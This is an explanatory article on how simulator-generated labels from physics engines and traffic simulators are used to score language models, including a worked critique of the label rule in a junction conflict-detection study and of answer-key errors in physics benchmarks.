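# Simulator labels as ground truth for language-model judgements: how they are made, checked and misread

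## What a simulator label is and what it is meant to show

A simulator label is an answer that a program computes from a simulated situation and that researchers treat as correct when they score a language model. Researchers often call these labels "ground truth" and use them to test how well models judge road traffic and the mechanics of falling, sliding and colliding bodies.

A language model might read that two cars are approaching a junction at 40 km/h, one from the north and one from the east, that each is 80 metres away, and that both drivers mean to go straight on. It has to say whether the cars conflict, and it answers yes. A separate program takes the same details, finds that the two paths cross, and divides distance by speed to get an arrival time of 7.2 seconds for both cars. Its output is also "yes", so the researchers mark the model's answer right. Masri, Ashqar and Elhenawy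 (2024) put questions much like this one to several language models in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Traffic Control Systems at Urban Intersections*, using a Python simulation as ground truth.

If the second car travels at 60 km/h instead, it arrives after 4.8 seconds, 2.4 seconds ahead of the first. Whether the program still outputs "conflict" depends on the largest gap in arrival times that its programmer chose to count as one. That choice is part of the label rule, the formula or threshold that turns simulated positions, speeds or forces into an answer such as "conflict" or "3.2 m/s". The language model's judgement is its own answer, which may be a number, a yes or no, a choice, a ranking or a recommendation.

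### What the simulators compute

For mechanics, the simulator is usually a physics engine, a program that computes the motion of bodies by stepping equations of motion through time. One such engine, MuJoCo, holds a state that consists mainly of the positions and velocities of all the bodies in the scene. The *Simulation* chapter of its documentation describes each step in two parts. The engine first computes accelerations from the state and the forces at work, including contact forces between bodies. It then advances the state by one short interval, the timestep, and starts again.

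For example, with a timestep of 0.005 seconds and gravity of 9.81 m/s², a ball dropped from rest gains about 0.049 m/s in the first step. If the simulator updates the speed first and then moves the ball at the new speed, the ball falls about a quarter of a millimetre in that step. After 200 steps, or one simulated second, it has fallen 4.93 metres.

A microscopic traffic simulator also advances in steps, but it moves each vehicle by rules for following, lane changing and giving way. SUMO, short for Simulation of Urban MObility, is a widely available program of this type, with a default step of one second. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), in *Traffic Microsimulation Fundamentals* (2004), describes what typically happens to a car behind another car within one step:

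1. The program computes an acceleration from the speeds of both cars, the distance between them and the reaction time of the driver behind.
2. It caps that acceleration at what the vehicle can manage, and at what keeps the car within its driver's desired speed.
3. It computes the acceleration that would preserve a minimum safe distance, and uses that value instead if it is lower.

In a traffic simulator, a car changes lanes only if the gap in the next lane exceeds the driver's "critical gap", the smallest gap the driver will accept. Many simulators also draw driver characteristics at random. In FHWA's example, a driver with an aggressiveness index of 7, on a scale from 1 (very aggressive) to 10 (very cautious), gets a free-flow speed of 97 km/h. So a traffic simulator's equations are largely assumptions about how people drive, unlike those in a physics engine, which come from mechanics.

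### From a run to a label

A run produces trajectories, and a trajectory is not yet an answer. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2008) is the manual for a program that reads the trajectories from a traffic simulator and picks out the conflicts. It defines a conflict as a situation in which two vehicles are on a collision course and one of them must take evasive action. To apply a definition like that, a program needs a number, and the commonest choice is time to collision:

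time to collision = gap between two road users ÷ speed at which the gap is closing

If a car is 30 metres behind another and the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 3 seconds, which is how long the cars will take to touch if neither driver changes speed or course. If the gap is constant or growing, the time to collision is undefined because the cars would not collide.

SUMO's *SSM Device*, the documentation of a component that logs encounters between vehicles, gives 3.0 seconds as the default threshold for this measure. The example is exactly at that threshold, and with a gap of 29 metres it would fall below it, at 2.9 seconds. The component can also use the deceleration that the car behind needs to avoid a crash, with a default threshold of 3.0 m/s². For the 29-metre gap, the required deceleration is 10² ÷ (2 × 29), or about 1.7 m/s². A researcher who used only the braking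 measure would therefore label the same encounter "no conflict".

### Other places to get a reference answer

A reference answer is whatever researchers score the model's judgement against, and a simulator is only one source of it.

A human label comes from a person who looks at the case and answers. *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series* (Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai, 2026) drew on a collection of about 25,000 snapshots of a simulated swarm, in which annotators had marked whether the swarm was aligned, flocking or grouping. These are human labels, even though a simulator produced the situations. Simulated situations and simulator labels are easy to confuse because "simulated data" can describe either.

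A textbook solution is found by applying known formulas to a fully specified problem. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lists several sets of test questions built on such problems, including PHYBench, which has 500 problems.

A field outcome is what was measured, or what happened, in the real world. FHWA used field outcomes to test a simulator. It modelled 83 intersections in British Columbia, simulated their morning peak traffic and compared the simulated conflicts with crash records.

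These sources can easily give different answers for a single pair of cars. A program may output "conflict" because the arrival times are close, while an engineer watching a film of the scene may see no conflict because one driver had plainly begun to slow down. The crash records for that day will probably contain nothing about the encounter.

### Answer key or tool

A test can also let the model use the simulator before it answers. In PhysMent, Chan and colleagues place a language model in one of 105 simulated mechanics scenes and give it 26 commands, which let it push objects, read positions or let time run. They then check its answer against the same simulator, MuJoCo. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 29.5% of the scenes right with at most five rounds of commands, and 66.7% with at most twenty. Such a score reflects how well a model plans and interprets experiments, which is a different skill from judging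 a situation from a description alone.

Mind's Eye, an earlier system that Chan and colleagues discuss, goes further. It turns a question into simulation code, runs the code once in MuJoCo and adds the output to the language model's prompt. The model's agreement with MuJoCo is then hardly surprising, since it has already read MuJoCo's result. In the junction question, the model reads only the text, and the simulator is used only to provide the answer that the model's answer is marked against.

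### What the score counts

Suppose researchers give a model 200 junction scenarios, and the simulator labels 60 of them "conflict" and 140 "no conflict". The counts in this example are invented.

| | Label: conflict | Label: no conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 45 | 20 |
| Model answers no | 15 | 120 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the model's answer matches the reference, here (45 + 120) ÷ 200, or 82.5%. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers for which the reference is also "yes", here 45 ÷ 65, or 69%. Recall is the share of the reference's "yes" cases for which the model also answers "yes", here 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. Accuracy should be read alongside precision and recall because it depends on how common conflicts are in the test. A model that always answered "no" would have 70% accuracy here, with a recall of zero.

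When the answer is a number, researchers also have to decide what counts as a match. Chan and colleagues accept an answer within 5% of the label, plus a small fixed margin so that the test still works when the label is zero. For a label of 3.2 m/s, the 5% allows an error of 0.16 m/s.

All of these figures are calculated as if the reference were true. When the reference is a simulator label, the "accuracy" a paper reports is an agreement score, the share of cases in which the model's judgement matches the label. The table does not record true accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the judgement is right about the world, or about the question as posed.

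### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished between verifying a simulation and validating it. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines verification as determining how far a simulation complies with its own specification, including its mathematical model. In practice, much of this work is checking that the program solves its equations correctly. The standard defines validation as determining how accurately the simulation represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses".

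The falling ball shows the difference between verification and validation. The exact solution for one second of free fall is 4.905 metres, and the stepping scheme gave 4.93, about 2.5 centimetres too far. Verification catches this kind of error, and a shorter timestep of 0.001 seconds cuts it to half a centimetre. No timestep is short enough to make the program predict how a sheet of paper falls, because the equation leaves out air resistance. Detecting that error is part of validation, which requires dropping real paper and comparing its fall with the prediction.

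Validation is therefore always relative to a purpose. An equation that ignores air resistance works well for a steel ball falling for one second, and validating a traffic simulator for travel times does not validate it for near misses. NASA defines a simulation's domain of validation as the range of inputs over which it compares well with its reference. The reference may be the real system, a similar system or a more detailed simulation, so a simulator can be called "validated" without anyone having compared it with the world. Shrikant and colleagues say that a credible simulation must be adequate for its purpose and that its implementation must match its specification.

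### Why researchers use simulator labels

Simulators are attractive partly because a program can directly read the speed of every car and the force at every contact. On a real road, somebody has to estimate speeds and gaps from video or sensors, with some error. Chan and colleagues give this direct access as one reason for choosing MuJoCo. Another is that MuJoCo is deterministic, so the same scene and settings produce the same result and the ground truth is reproducible. SUMO's runs are also deterministic by default, with options for adding randomness.

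Once the program exists, researchers can also generate as many labelled cases as they need for training and testing. They can draw new starting positions and speeds at random, compute each label with almost no extra effort, and vary one quantity at a time, such as the number of vehicles. New cases help avoid a common problem with published test questions, whose answers may have appeared word for word in a model's training text.

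Data on some situations is hard to collect without a simulator. Serious crashes are rare at any one junction, and nobody can stage them with real drivers for a test. A simulator can produce a thousand near misses without harming anyone. FHWA likens a simulation run to an experiment in the laboratory rather than in the field.

Finally, a simulator can label cases without an annotator looking at each one. Expert assessment takes time and experts can disagree, as Shrikant and colleagues describe for the related task of judging whether a simulation is credible. Chan and colleagues stress that their answers are "verified by the physics engine, not a human-authored key". People still write the scenes and the label rule, but the rule then applies to every case in the same way.

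These are substantial advantages, and for many questions no other source could supply as many labels. But they concern the cost, consistency and quantity of the labels, while a reader of a published score usually wants to know how well the model judges the situations in question.

### The inference from agreement to good judgement

Getting from a high agreement score to that conclusion takes an argument, which most evaluations leave unstated. It has four premises:

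1. **The simulator computes its own situation correctly.** Given the starting positions, the speeds and the rules of motion, the program returns the label that those inputs and the label rule really imply.
2. **The text that the model reads fixes that same situation.** Whatever the label depends on, such as lanes, speeds, priority and the meaning of "conflict", a careful reader could recover from the description.
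3. **What holds in the simulator holds in the world.** If the program labels two cars as conflicting, two real cars in that position would conflict.
4. **Agreement reflects judgement and not knowledge of the label rule.** The model matches the labels because it works out what the cars will do, and not because it has picked up the formula or the cut-off behind them.

Conclusion: the model judges such situations well.

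The first premise concerns verification, the second the wording of the question, and the third validation, with real junctions as the intended use. If the first two hold, the label is the right answer to the question as the model received it. If the third also holds, that answer also holds on real roads. The fourth premise concerns the model. Even if every label were correct, a model could match them all by applying a 3-second cut-off and still be unable to tell a dangerous approach from a safe one where that cut-off is a poor guide.

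## Labels from a physics engine

In mechanics, a program can write the questions as well as the answers. Sim2Reason, which is built on MuJoCo, does this. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) designed it mainly to train language models, but in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* they also propose its questions as a test of physical reasoning. Others have adopted the same design. *Synthetic Physics as Supervision*, for example, describes 14,597 scenes of solid bodies and fluids, with answers read directly from the simulator's state.

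### How Sim2Reason makes a question

Sim2Reason assembles each scene from a small description language with three levels. A body is a single object, such as a block, a pulley or a disc, with adjustable properties such as mass and radius. An entity is a group of bodies joined in a way that makes physical sense, so a block may rest on a prism but not the reverse. A scene is a random selection of entities, which the program connects only at points the designers allowed.

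Each body has one template for the MuJoCo scene file and another for an English description. The program fills both with the same numbers, so a 3 kg block in the text is also a 3 kg block in the simulation. This supports the premise that the text specifies the same situation as the simulator, but only to the extent that the templates match. If the English template for a pulley omitted the fact that it has mass, every question with that pulley would have the same gap.

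MuJoCo then runs the scene, and the program records the position, velocity, acceleration, momentum and energy of each body, along with the tension in each string and the forces at each contact. Reading a speed from this record requires no threshold, so the label rule is about as simple as possible. A question such as "does the ball hit the wall?" also requires a definition of a hit. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, generate small programs that detect named events, such as a rigid collision, in a raw record, and use them to help language models interpret simulations. Such a detector could also serve as a label rule, and the answer would then depend on how it defines a collision.

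Some runs go wrong partway through, for instance when a block hits a pulley or falls off its plane. Sim2Reason does not vary the length of a pulley's string, because the length usually does not affect the motion. But the length does matter once the block reaches the pulley, and a reader who does not know the length cannot tell when that happens.

The program looks for these events by searching for spikes in acceleration. It slides a window along the record and computes the mean and standard deviation of the readings in it. If any reading lies at least five standard deviations from the mean, the program cuts the record at the start of that window and takes questions only from the earlier part. A lone spike among n readings can lie at most √(n − 1) standard deviations from their mean, so it can reach this threshold only if the window holds at least 26 readings. A gentle contact may not trigger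 the cut. Still, the cut removes many labels that depend on an event missing from the text.

The program writes a question by picking a body, a quantity and a time at random. The label for a numeric question, such as "What is the velocity of block A at 3 s?", is the recorded value. An earlier, anonymous draft of *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* includes an example with several objects on a flat table, including two 1 kg blocks joined by a spring. The label for the velocity of the second of these blocks after 5.44 seconds is 0.8802 m/s.

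A reverse question gives the outcome of a scene and asks for one of the parameters that produced it. The label is the value the program used, which is a correct answer but may not be the only one. On level ground and without air resistance, a ball launched at 30 degrees lands as far away as one launched at 60 degrees with the same speed. If the question gives the distance and asks for the angle, the label is only one of two correct answers.

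A symbolic question replaces the numbers with letters and asks for a formula. MuJoCo outputs numbers, so a run cannot supply that formula directly. One way to check a model's formula is to substitute the scene's values and compare the result with the simulator's recorded value, but a wrong formula can give the right number for one set of values. Numeric questions have the most direct labels, and Prabhudesai and colleagues used these questions for their main training runs.

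### Tolerance and shortcuts

Like PhysMent, Sim2Reason accepts an answer within 5% of the label. Prabhudesai and colleagues chose a tolerance because the simulator's numbers are approximations, and a model that solves the equations exactly should not be marked wrong for differing slightly from them.

A tolerance can also let faulty reasoning pass, as can the structure of a scene. In one example, a block of mass m sits on a movable wedge of mass M, and a weak model treats the two as a single object of mass M + m. For some questions, this gives the same number as the correct analysis.

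The program finds these questions by building simplified versions of each scene. It removes one entity at a time, or replaces a joint with a rigid connection, and reruns the simulation. If any simplified version gives the same answer as the full scene, the program drops the question. This removed about 15% of the questions.

The dropped questions had correct labels, but a model could match them without understanding the scene, which undermines the premise that agreement reflects judgement. The filter also seems to help with training. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, scored 13.15% on 77 olympiad problems after training with the filter and 7.14% after training without it. The difference is four or five problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

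The filter has to treat any two answers within 5% of each other as the same, because the grading accepts errors of that size. Suppose a force of 20.6 N pulls a 10 kg crate, with a 0.3 kg cart tied behind it, along a frictionless floor. The acceleration is 2.00 m/s². A model that ignores the cart gets 2.06 m/s², which is 3% too high and therefore counts as correct. A filter that looked for identical answers would keep this question, because removing the cart changes the result.

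Filtering also makes the questions less useful as a test. Knowing which parts of a scene can be ignored is a large part of physical judgement, and the remaining questions do not measure it.

### Simulated questions as a benchmark

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared models' scores on simulated questions with their scores on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, to test whether the simulated scores reflect ability beyond the simulator. Across models, the Spearman correlation was 0.79. This statistic compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

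The paper's text does not state how many models this figure is based on. The earlier draft reported a correlation of 0.975 and plotted five models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five models give a correlation of 0.975 when the two rankings match except for one tie. Three of the five are different sizes of GPT-5, which would probably rank in order of size on almost any test of reasoning.

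With so few models, a high correlation is weak evidence. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 8 of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more with any fixed ranking, so unrelated scores would reach that level about 7% of the time. The olympiad scores are also noisy. The models scored roughly 30% to 42% on 77 problems, each with a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so neighbouring models could easily change places on a different set of problems.

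Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so even a perfect correlation would not make the simulated score a measure of real-world accuracy. Halving every model's simulated score would leave the correlation unchanged. Before any training on simulated questions, Qwen3-30B correctly answered 14.8% of the numeric simulated questions, 35.6% of the olympiad problems and 53.9% of a set of textbook problems. The 14.8% may help predict which models Qwen3-30B will beat, but not how often it is right about anything else.

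The olympiad is also an odd proxy for real-world reasoning, because its answers are textbook solutions to idealised problems, derived from the same mechanics that MuJoCo approximates. The project page for *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* therefore goes beyond the evidence when it claims that simulated scores can "reliably predict real-world reasoning ability". The paper is more careful, and warns that simulator-generated data may contain assumptions that fail in the real world.

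The comparison is also becoming dated. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* reports that several systems now perform at gold-medal level on olympiad physics. The comparison ranked models that solved about a third of the problems, so it gives little evidence about whether simulated questions can separate models that solve most of them.

### Letting the model run the experiment

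Pairing language models with MuJoCo goes back to Mind's Eye in 2022. Its test set, UTOPIA, has 39 subtasks in six kinds of scene, including free fall, friction and elastic collisions.

PhysMent, the test in which a model experiments in a MuJoCo scene before answering, covers the same physics but deliberately omits information. For example, a model may have to find a coefficient of friction by tilting a ramp until a block begins to slide. Chan and colleagues class a scene as hard if their reference solution takes more than three interventions, with later ones depending on earlier results. They class it as "multi" if it requires at least two physical concepts. Some scenes contain hidden objects, and others require the model to add an object for comparison. A model that runs out of rounds before answering gets no credit for the scene.

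They tested seven models with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 rounds. Averaged over the four limits, overall accuracy ranged from 28.6% for Qwen 3.5 to 50.0% for GPT-5.5. The table gives three models' results on the standard scenes, which have no hidden or added objects.

| Scenes | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one concept | 80.6% | 72.2% | 25.0% |
| Hard, one concept | 36.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
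| Easy, several concepts | 41.7% | 45.0% | 21.7% |
| Hard, several concepts | 66.7% | 58.3% | 71.7% |

All three models did much better on hard scenes with several concepts than on hard scenes with one. Chan and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was carrying out a long experiment, not the physics. Allowing more rounds did not always help, and GPT-5.5 stayed close to 50% at every round limit.

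### When the key and the engine disagree

PhysMent stores each scene's answer in a file next to the scene, although Chan and colleagues describe the answers as verified by the physics engine. In some of their own examples of failed runs, the stored answer does not match the simulation.

In one scene, the question is which of two blocks will travel further after the same push. One block is labelled low-friction and the other high-friction, and the stored answer is the low-friction block. In the simulation, the block labelled low-friction moved 0.100 metres and the other moved 4.001 metres, because the scene file contained the wrong friction coefficients. A Kimi model detected that the result made no physical sense, but it reported what it had measured and was marked wrong.

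In another scene, the task is to find the rotational energy of a disc with a stated mass of 2 kg. The engine calculated a mass of 3.14 kg from the disc's shape and density. GPT-5.5 read this value from the simulator and answered 19.6 joules, while the stored answer, based on 2 kg, was 12.5 joules.

In both scenes, MuJoCo may have simulated its own situation correctly, but the text did not accurately describe that situation. A simple precaution is to run a reference solution in the engine before releasing a scene and compare the result with the stored answer.

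Errors in scene files are easy to make. Prabhudesai and colleagues asked a language model to build simulations of three published physics problems. It succeeded with one when writing MuJoCo's scene format directly, and with all three, after minor corrections, when using Sim2Reason's description language. The trial was very small, but the result fits the idea that a restricted language prevents some mistakes.

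A key can also contain the answer to a different question. In one PhysMent scene, the question was which of two ropes has the higher tension. A model named the correct rope, but the key contained the number of the weight hanging from that rope. Chan and colleagues also changed 150 results from fail to pass, across 33 scenes, because the strict matching program had rejected acceptable answers over naming, rounding, wording or format. These corrections affected about 5% of the 2,940 runs (seven models, four limits and 105 scenes).

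### Numerical error

Even with a perfect description, the label can be inaccurate because the simulator advances time in discrete steps. For the falling ball, the relative error in the distance equals the timestep divided by the time elapsed, so the error is largest in short runs. At PhysMent's timestep of 0.005 seconds, the error after a tenth of a second is 5%, and a model that gives the exact answer is at the edge of being marked wrong.

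Contact causes larger problems. MuJoCo's contact model is an approximation that its developers chose partly for convenience, although the CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations* says the idea behind Sim2Reason is that physics simulators "already encode the rules of nature". MuJoCo's documentation gives the example of a body that pushes against a wall without moving. If the wall is perfectly hard, the strength of the push can't be determined from the body's motion. MuJoCo therefore uses soft contacts, which behave roughly like stiff springs with damping.

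That spring's settings determine how high a ball bounces. The defaults are a time constant of 0.02 seconds and a damping ratio of 1, according to *MuJoCo Integration*, part of the documentation for Newton, another simulator that can use MuJoCo's solver. In a simple damped-spring model with these values, a ball leaves the floor at about 14% of its impact speed. Dropped from 2 metres, it would rise less than 4 centimetres. The contact would last about 0.04 seconds, or eight of PhysMent's timesteps.

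A researcher who left these settings at their defaults would have an answer key in which balls barely bounce. Prabhudesai and colleagues avoided this by extending the simulator to let them set how bouncy each collision is. Default settings in other engines need the same attention. For instance, Rapier's *Integration parameters* describes the engine's defaults as suited to video games and animations, and suggests changing them for more realistic simulations.

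Some motion is also sensitive to its starting conditions. When several balls collide in turn, a tiny difference in the first impact changes the angle of the next, and the difference grows. If it doubles every half second, an error of a tenth of a millimetre becomes about 10 centimetres after five seconds. A reader who starts from the rounded numbers in the text may therefore reach a different answer from the simulator's without making any mistake.

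One can check for this problem by running the scene with half the timestep, and again with the starting values shifted by as much as they were rounded in the text. Repeating the run unchanged will not reveal it, because MuJoCo is deterministic. If the label changes by more than the tolerance, the question should end at an earlier time or be dropped.

### Missing information

A label can be numerically exact and still be only one of many defensible answers. Suppose a question reads: "A ball is dropped from 2 metres onto a hard floor. How high does it bounce?" The answer depends on the coefficient of restitution, which is the ball's speed just after the impact divided by its speed just before. Height is proportional to the square of speed, so

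rebound height = restitution² × drop height

A ball dropped from 2 metres rebounds to 1.28 metres (0.8² × 2) if its restitution is 0.8, and to 0.72 metres (0.6² × 2) if it is 0.6. If the scene file contains 0.8 and the text does not mention restitution, the answer key will contain 1.28 metres. With a 5% tolerance, an answer scores the point only if it is based on a restitution between about 0.78 and 0.82. The scorer therefore rejects 0.72 metres, which rests on an equally reasonable assumption. It also rejects the best answer, which is that the height depends on the ball.

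The most direct remedy is to write every parameter that affects the answer into the question, as Sim2Reason's templates are designed to do. The label then follows from the question, but the question becomes easier to solve by formula and no longer tests whether the model can estimate how bouncy a real ball is.

Widening the tolerance works less well here. The tolerance around 1.28 metres would have to be about 44% to include 0.72 metres. The scorer would then also accept 1.6 metres, which is the result of using the correct restitution of 0.8 without squaring it. A wide tolerance makes sense when the missing detail has a small effect, such as air resistance on a steel ball over a short fall.

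The remaining option is to label the case undetermined. The researcher runs the simulation with a range of plausible values for whatever the text leaves out. If the results differ by more than the tolerance, the correct answer becomes "not enough information", or a height given together with the assumption behind it. Someone still has to decide which values are plausible, though for some questions that choice doesn't affect the answer. For example, if the question is whether the dropped ball will bounce higher than 2 metres, the answer is "no" for every restitution up to 1.

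## Labels from a traffic simulation: the junction study

A program can read a ball's speed from a simulator's record, but it needs a label rule to decide whether two cars conflict. The junction study by Masri and colleagues (*Vehicles*, January 2025) is a useful case because the paper prints one scenario with its complete label, so a reader can recompute the label.

The study proposed that language models could act as traffic controllers, detecting conflicts at a junction and telling drivers who should yield. It tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Today's models are far stronger than these 2024 models, so the scores are now of interest mainly as evidence about the labels.

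### How the program makes a scenario and its label

The junction has four legs with two incoming lanes each. For every scenario, a Python program creates cars at random and gives each one a lane, a speed, a distance from the junction, a direction of approach and an exit. In the scenarios the paper describes in full sentences, speeds run from 20 to 79 km/h and distances from 65 to 446 metres.

The program then works out the label:

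1. It divides each car's distance by its speed to get an arrival time.
2. It checks whether the movements of two cars could bring their paths together.
3. It checks whether the two cars would arrive "within a close time interval".
4. If both checks are positive, it records a conflict, decides which car must yield and calculates waiting times.

The junction follows familiar priority rules. Cars going straight generally go before turning cars, and a car turning left waits for cars turning right. If two cars arrive together and neither has clear priority, the one on the right goes first.

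The journal version also describes an environment that moves the cars in steps of 0.5 seconds and checks for overlapping paths. The steps are coarse, since a car at 50 km/h travels 6.9 metres in each one, more than its own length. But the printed label can't come from cars overlapping, because in one of its conflicts the second car is still 27 metres short of the junction when the first one arrives. The label seems to be based only on arrival times calculated as if every driver held a constant speed.

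A template turns each scenario into English for the language model. It describes a car approaching from the north as "moving north", when the car is moving south. This error is probably harmless because reversing all four directions rotates the whole scene by 180 degrees, so the same paths still cross.

A more serious gap is that neither the sample prompt nor the paper specifies how close in time two arrivals must be to count as a conflict. The prompt lists the exits that each lane leads to, and the model must decide whether there is "a potential conflict". The paper refers to a "close time interval" but gives no number for it.

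### Recomputing the printed example

The printed scenario has four cars. The first in the table travels at 46.17 km/h, or 12.83 m/s, so it covers its 74.59 metres in 5.8 seconds.

| Car | Comes from | Exit | Speed (km/h) | Distance (m) | Arrival (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2432 | north | H | 46.17 | 74.59 | 5.8 |
| V5182 | west | D | 47.69 | 94.67 | 7.1 |
| V6439 | east | B | 53.37 | 107.50 | 7.3 |
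| V7155 | north | D | 30.86 | 88.54 | 10.3 |

Four cars make six pairs, and the program labelled four of those pairs as conflicts. The last two columns show how the program would label the same pairs if it counted only arrivals within 3 seconds or 1 second of each other.

| Pair | Gap (s) | Printed label | 3 s cut-off | 1 s cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V7155 and V5182 | 3.2 | conflict | none | none |
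| V7155 and V6439 | 3.1 | conflict | none | none |
| V6439 and V2432 | 1.4 | conflict | conflict | none |
| V5182 and V2432 | 1.3 | conflict | conflict | none |
| V7155 and V2432 | 4.5 | none | none | none |
| V6439 and V5182 | 0.1 | none | none | none |

If the program used a single cut-off, it must have been at least 3.2 seconds. A cut-off of 3 seconds leaves two conflicts, so the answer to the yes-or-no question stays "yes" but half the yielding instructions disappear. With a cut-off of 1 second, there are no conflicts and the answer becomes "no". So a model could compute every arrival time correctly, apply a 1-second standard and be marked wrong.

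Researchers can choose a cut-off openly by reporting it along with its error rates. *Multi-Pedestrian Safety Warning at Urban Intersections Use Case of Digital Twin* (2026) compared a program's collision warnings with the collisions that occurred in a simulation, using time-to-collision cut-offs between 0.1 and 1.2 seconds. Time to collision is a different quantity from the gap between two arrivals. The best cut-off was 1.1 seconds, which had a true positive rate of 95.8% but a false positive rate of 40%.

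### Which paths meet

The closest pair in the example, V6439 and V5182, arrive 0.1 seconds apart but do not count as a conflict, so the path check must have ruled them out. This check affects the label as much as the cut-off does, and it also depends on where the exits are, which the prompt leaves out.

A patient reader can work out where the relevant exits are. Lanes from the north, south and west lead to exit D, but none from the east does, so D is presumably on the east leg. The same reasoning puts B on the north leg and H on the west leg. V7155 is therefore turning left, V5182 is going straight, and V6439 and V2432 are turning right.

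Where people drive on the right, a car turning right stays close to its own corner. V6439 and V2432 turn at different corners, so they never meet. V2432 also stays clear of V5182, which enters from the other side of the west leg, and V6439 stays clear of V7155. Only the paths of V7155 and V5182 meet, because both cars are heading for exit D.

On this reading, only one of the four labelled conflicts is real, and its gap is 3.2 seconds. A 3-second cut-off would remove it and keep two conflicts between cars whose paths never meet. An engineer who used both ordinary geometry and a 3-second cut-off would answer "no conflict" for the whole scene.

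The four labelled pairs are exactly those that approach at right angles to each other. The program may have compared the directions of approach and ignored the exits, but a single example can't establish that.

The yielding instructions have a similar problem. In the program's output, V5182 must yield to V2432, although V5182 is going straight and V2432 is turning. The right-hand rule would not give V2432 priority either, because it comes from the left of V5182. The instruction does fit the order of arrival, since the printed priority list runs from the earliest car to the latest. A model that applied the stated traffic rules to this pair would contradict the label.

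The waiting times are even harder to reconstruct. V6439 has to wait 3 seconds for a car that arrives 1.4 seconds before it, while V7155, which yields to two cars, waits 2 seconds. The paper gives no formula for these numbers, so a model without training examples could only guess them.

### Cars in the same lane

Another scenario in the paper raises the question of what counts as a conflict. Vehicles V5009 and V3191 are in the same lane and heading for the same exit. V5009 is travelling at 45.37 km/h, and V3191 is about 81 metres behind it at 68.86 km/h. If both keep a constant speed, V3191 reaches V5009 after about 12 seconds, some 62 metres before the junction.

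The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini answered that there was no conflict and told both cars to continue. Masri and colleagues present this as a correctly recognised safe scene. The answer is defensible because the driver behind has 12 seconds to slow down. But V7155 in the first example had 10 seconds before it reached the junction, and the program labelled it as part of two conflicts. V3191 avoids running into the back of V5009 only if its driver reacts, and if drivers can be trusted to react, most of the crossing conflicts disappear too.

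### The scores

The researchers built three sets of scenarios: one with four cars per scene, one with eight, and one with two to eight. They divided the scenarios into 7,000 for training, 2,000 for testing and 1,000 for validation (checking progress during training). They tested models as released ("untrained" below) and after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples).

According to the published counts for the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, each test set had 1,000 scenes labelled "conflict" and 1,000 labelled "no conflict". Random guessing would therefore score 50%, give or take about 2 percentage points.

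| Cars per scene | GPT-4o-mini, untrained | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Gemini 1.5, untrained | Gemini 1.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 61.9% | 83.0% | 61.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 53.6% | 81.0% | 50.9% | 51.5% |
| 8 | 50.8% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 49.1% |

Only GPT-4o-mini clearly learned the task. Of the 15 results for the Gemini and Llama models, 12 lie between 48.2% and 52.9%, which is close to guessing. Gemini 1.5 lost 13 points on the mixed set after fine-tuning. Masri and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the fine-tuning process may have caused the poor results, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

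The answer format may also have hurt the untrained models' performance. The paper describes its prompts as chain-of-thought prompts, which normally tell a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the sample prompt, however, the answer must be only "Yes" or "No", followed by a fixed report if there is a conflict. A model that follows this format with four cars has to do four divisions and compare six pairs of cars before writing its first word. With eight cars there are 28 pairs, which probably explains part of the drop from 81% to 71%.

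The paper's reported precision and recall match its own counts in all three sets only if "no conflict" is the class to be detected. On the mixed set, it reports a recall of 0.85 as evidence that the model finds actual conflicts. That figure matches the 849 of 1,000 conflict-free scenes the model classified correctly. The model found 820 of the 1,000 labelled conflicts, a recall of 0.82. The difference is largest with eight cars, where the reported recall is 0.74 but the model found only 676 of the 1,000 conflicts.

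### Two readings of the gain

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement score by about 20 points with eight cars and by 27 points with four. The model may have become better at judging traffic by learning to work out arrival times, keep track of several cars and notice which ones would meet.

Alternatively, the model may have learned the label rule. The prompt never states the cut-off, but 7,000 labelled examples contain plenty of evidence about it, as well as evidence about which pairs the program treats as crossing. A model could learn both without understanding traffic any better.

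Both readings are probably partly right. A model needs a rough sense of arrival times to apply the cut-off, and that is a real part of judging traffic. But a model can't work out the label rule from the prompt, so some of the gain very likely came from learning that rule.

A first test would be to add the cut-off and the program's definition of crossing paths to the untrained model's prompt, and let the model write out its working. If its score rose to about 83%, the missing rule and the lack of room to write out the calculation would be enough to explain the original gap. If it stayed near 60%, the model could not do the calculation even with the rule, and fine-tuning must have taught it more than the cut-off.

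A second test changes the rule for the fine-tuned model. Suppose the program's cut-off is 4 seconds. The researchers pick scenes in which the closest crossing pair is between 2 and 4 seconds apart, and tell the model to count only gaps below 2 seconds. The correct answer changes from "yes" to "no" in all these scenes. A model that works out arrival times and follows the instruction will change its answers, whereas one that has learned the old cut-off will keep answering "yes". Scenes outside this range should be excluded from the score, because their labels are the same under both rules.

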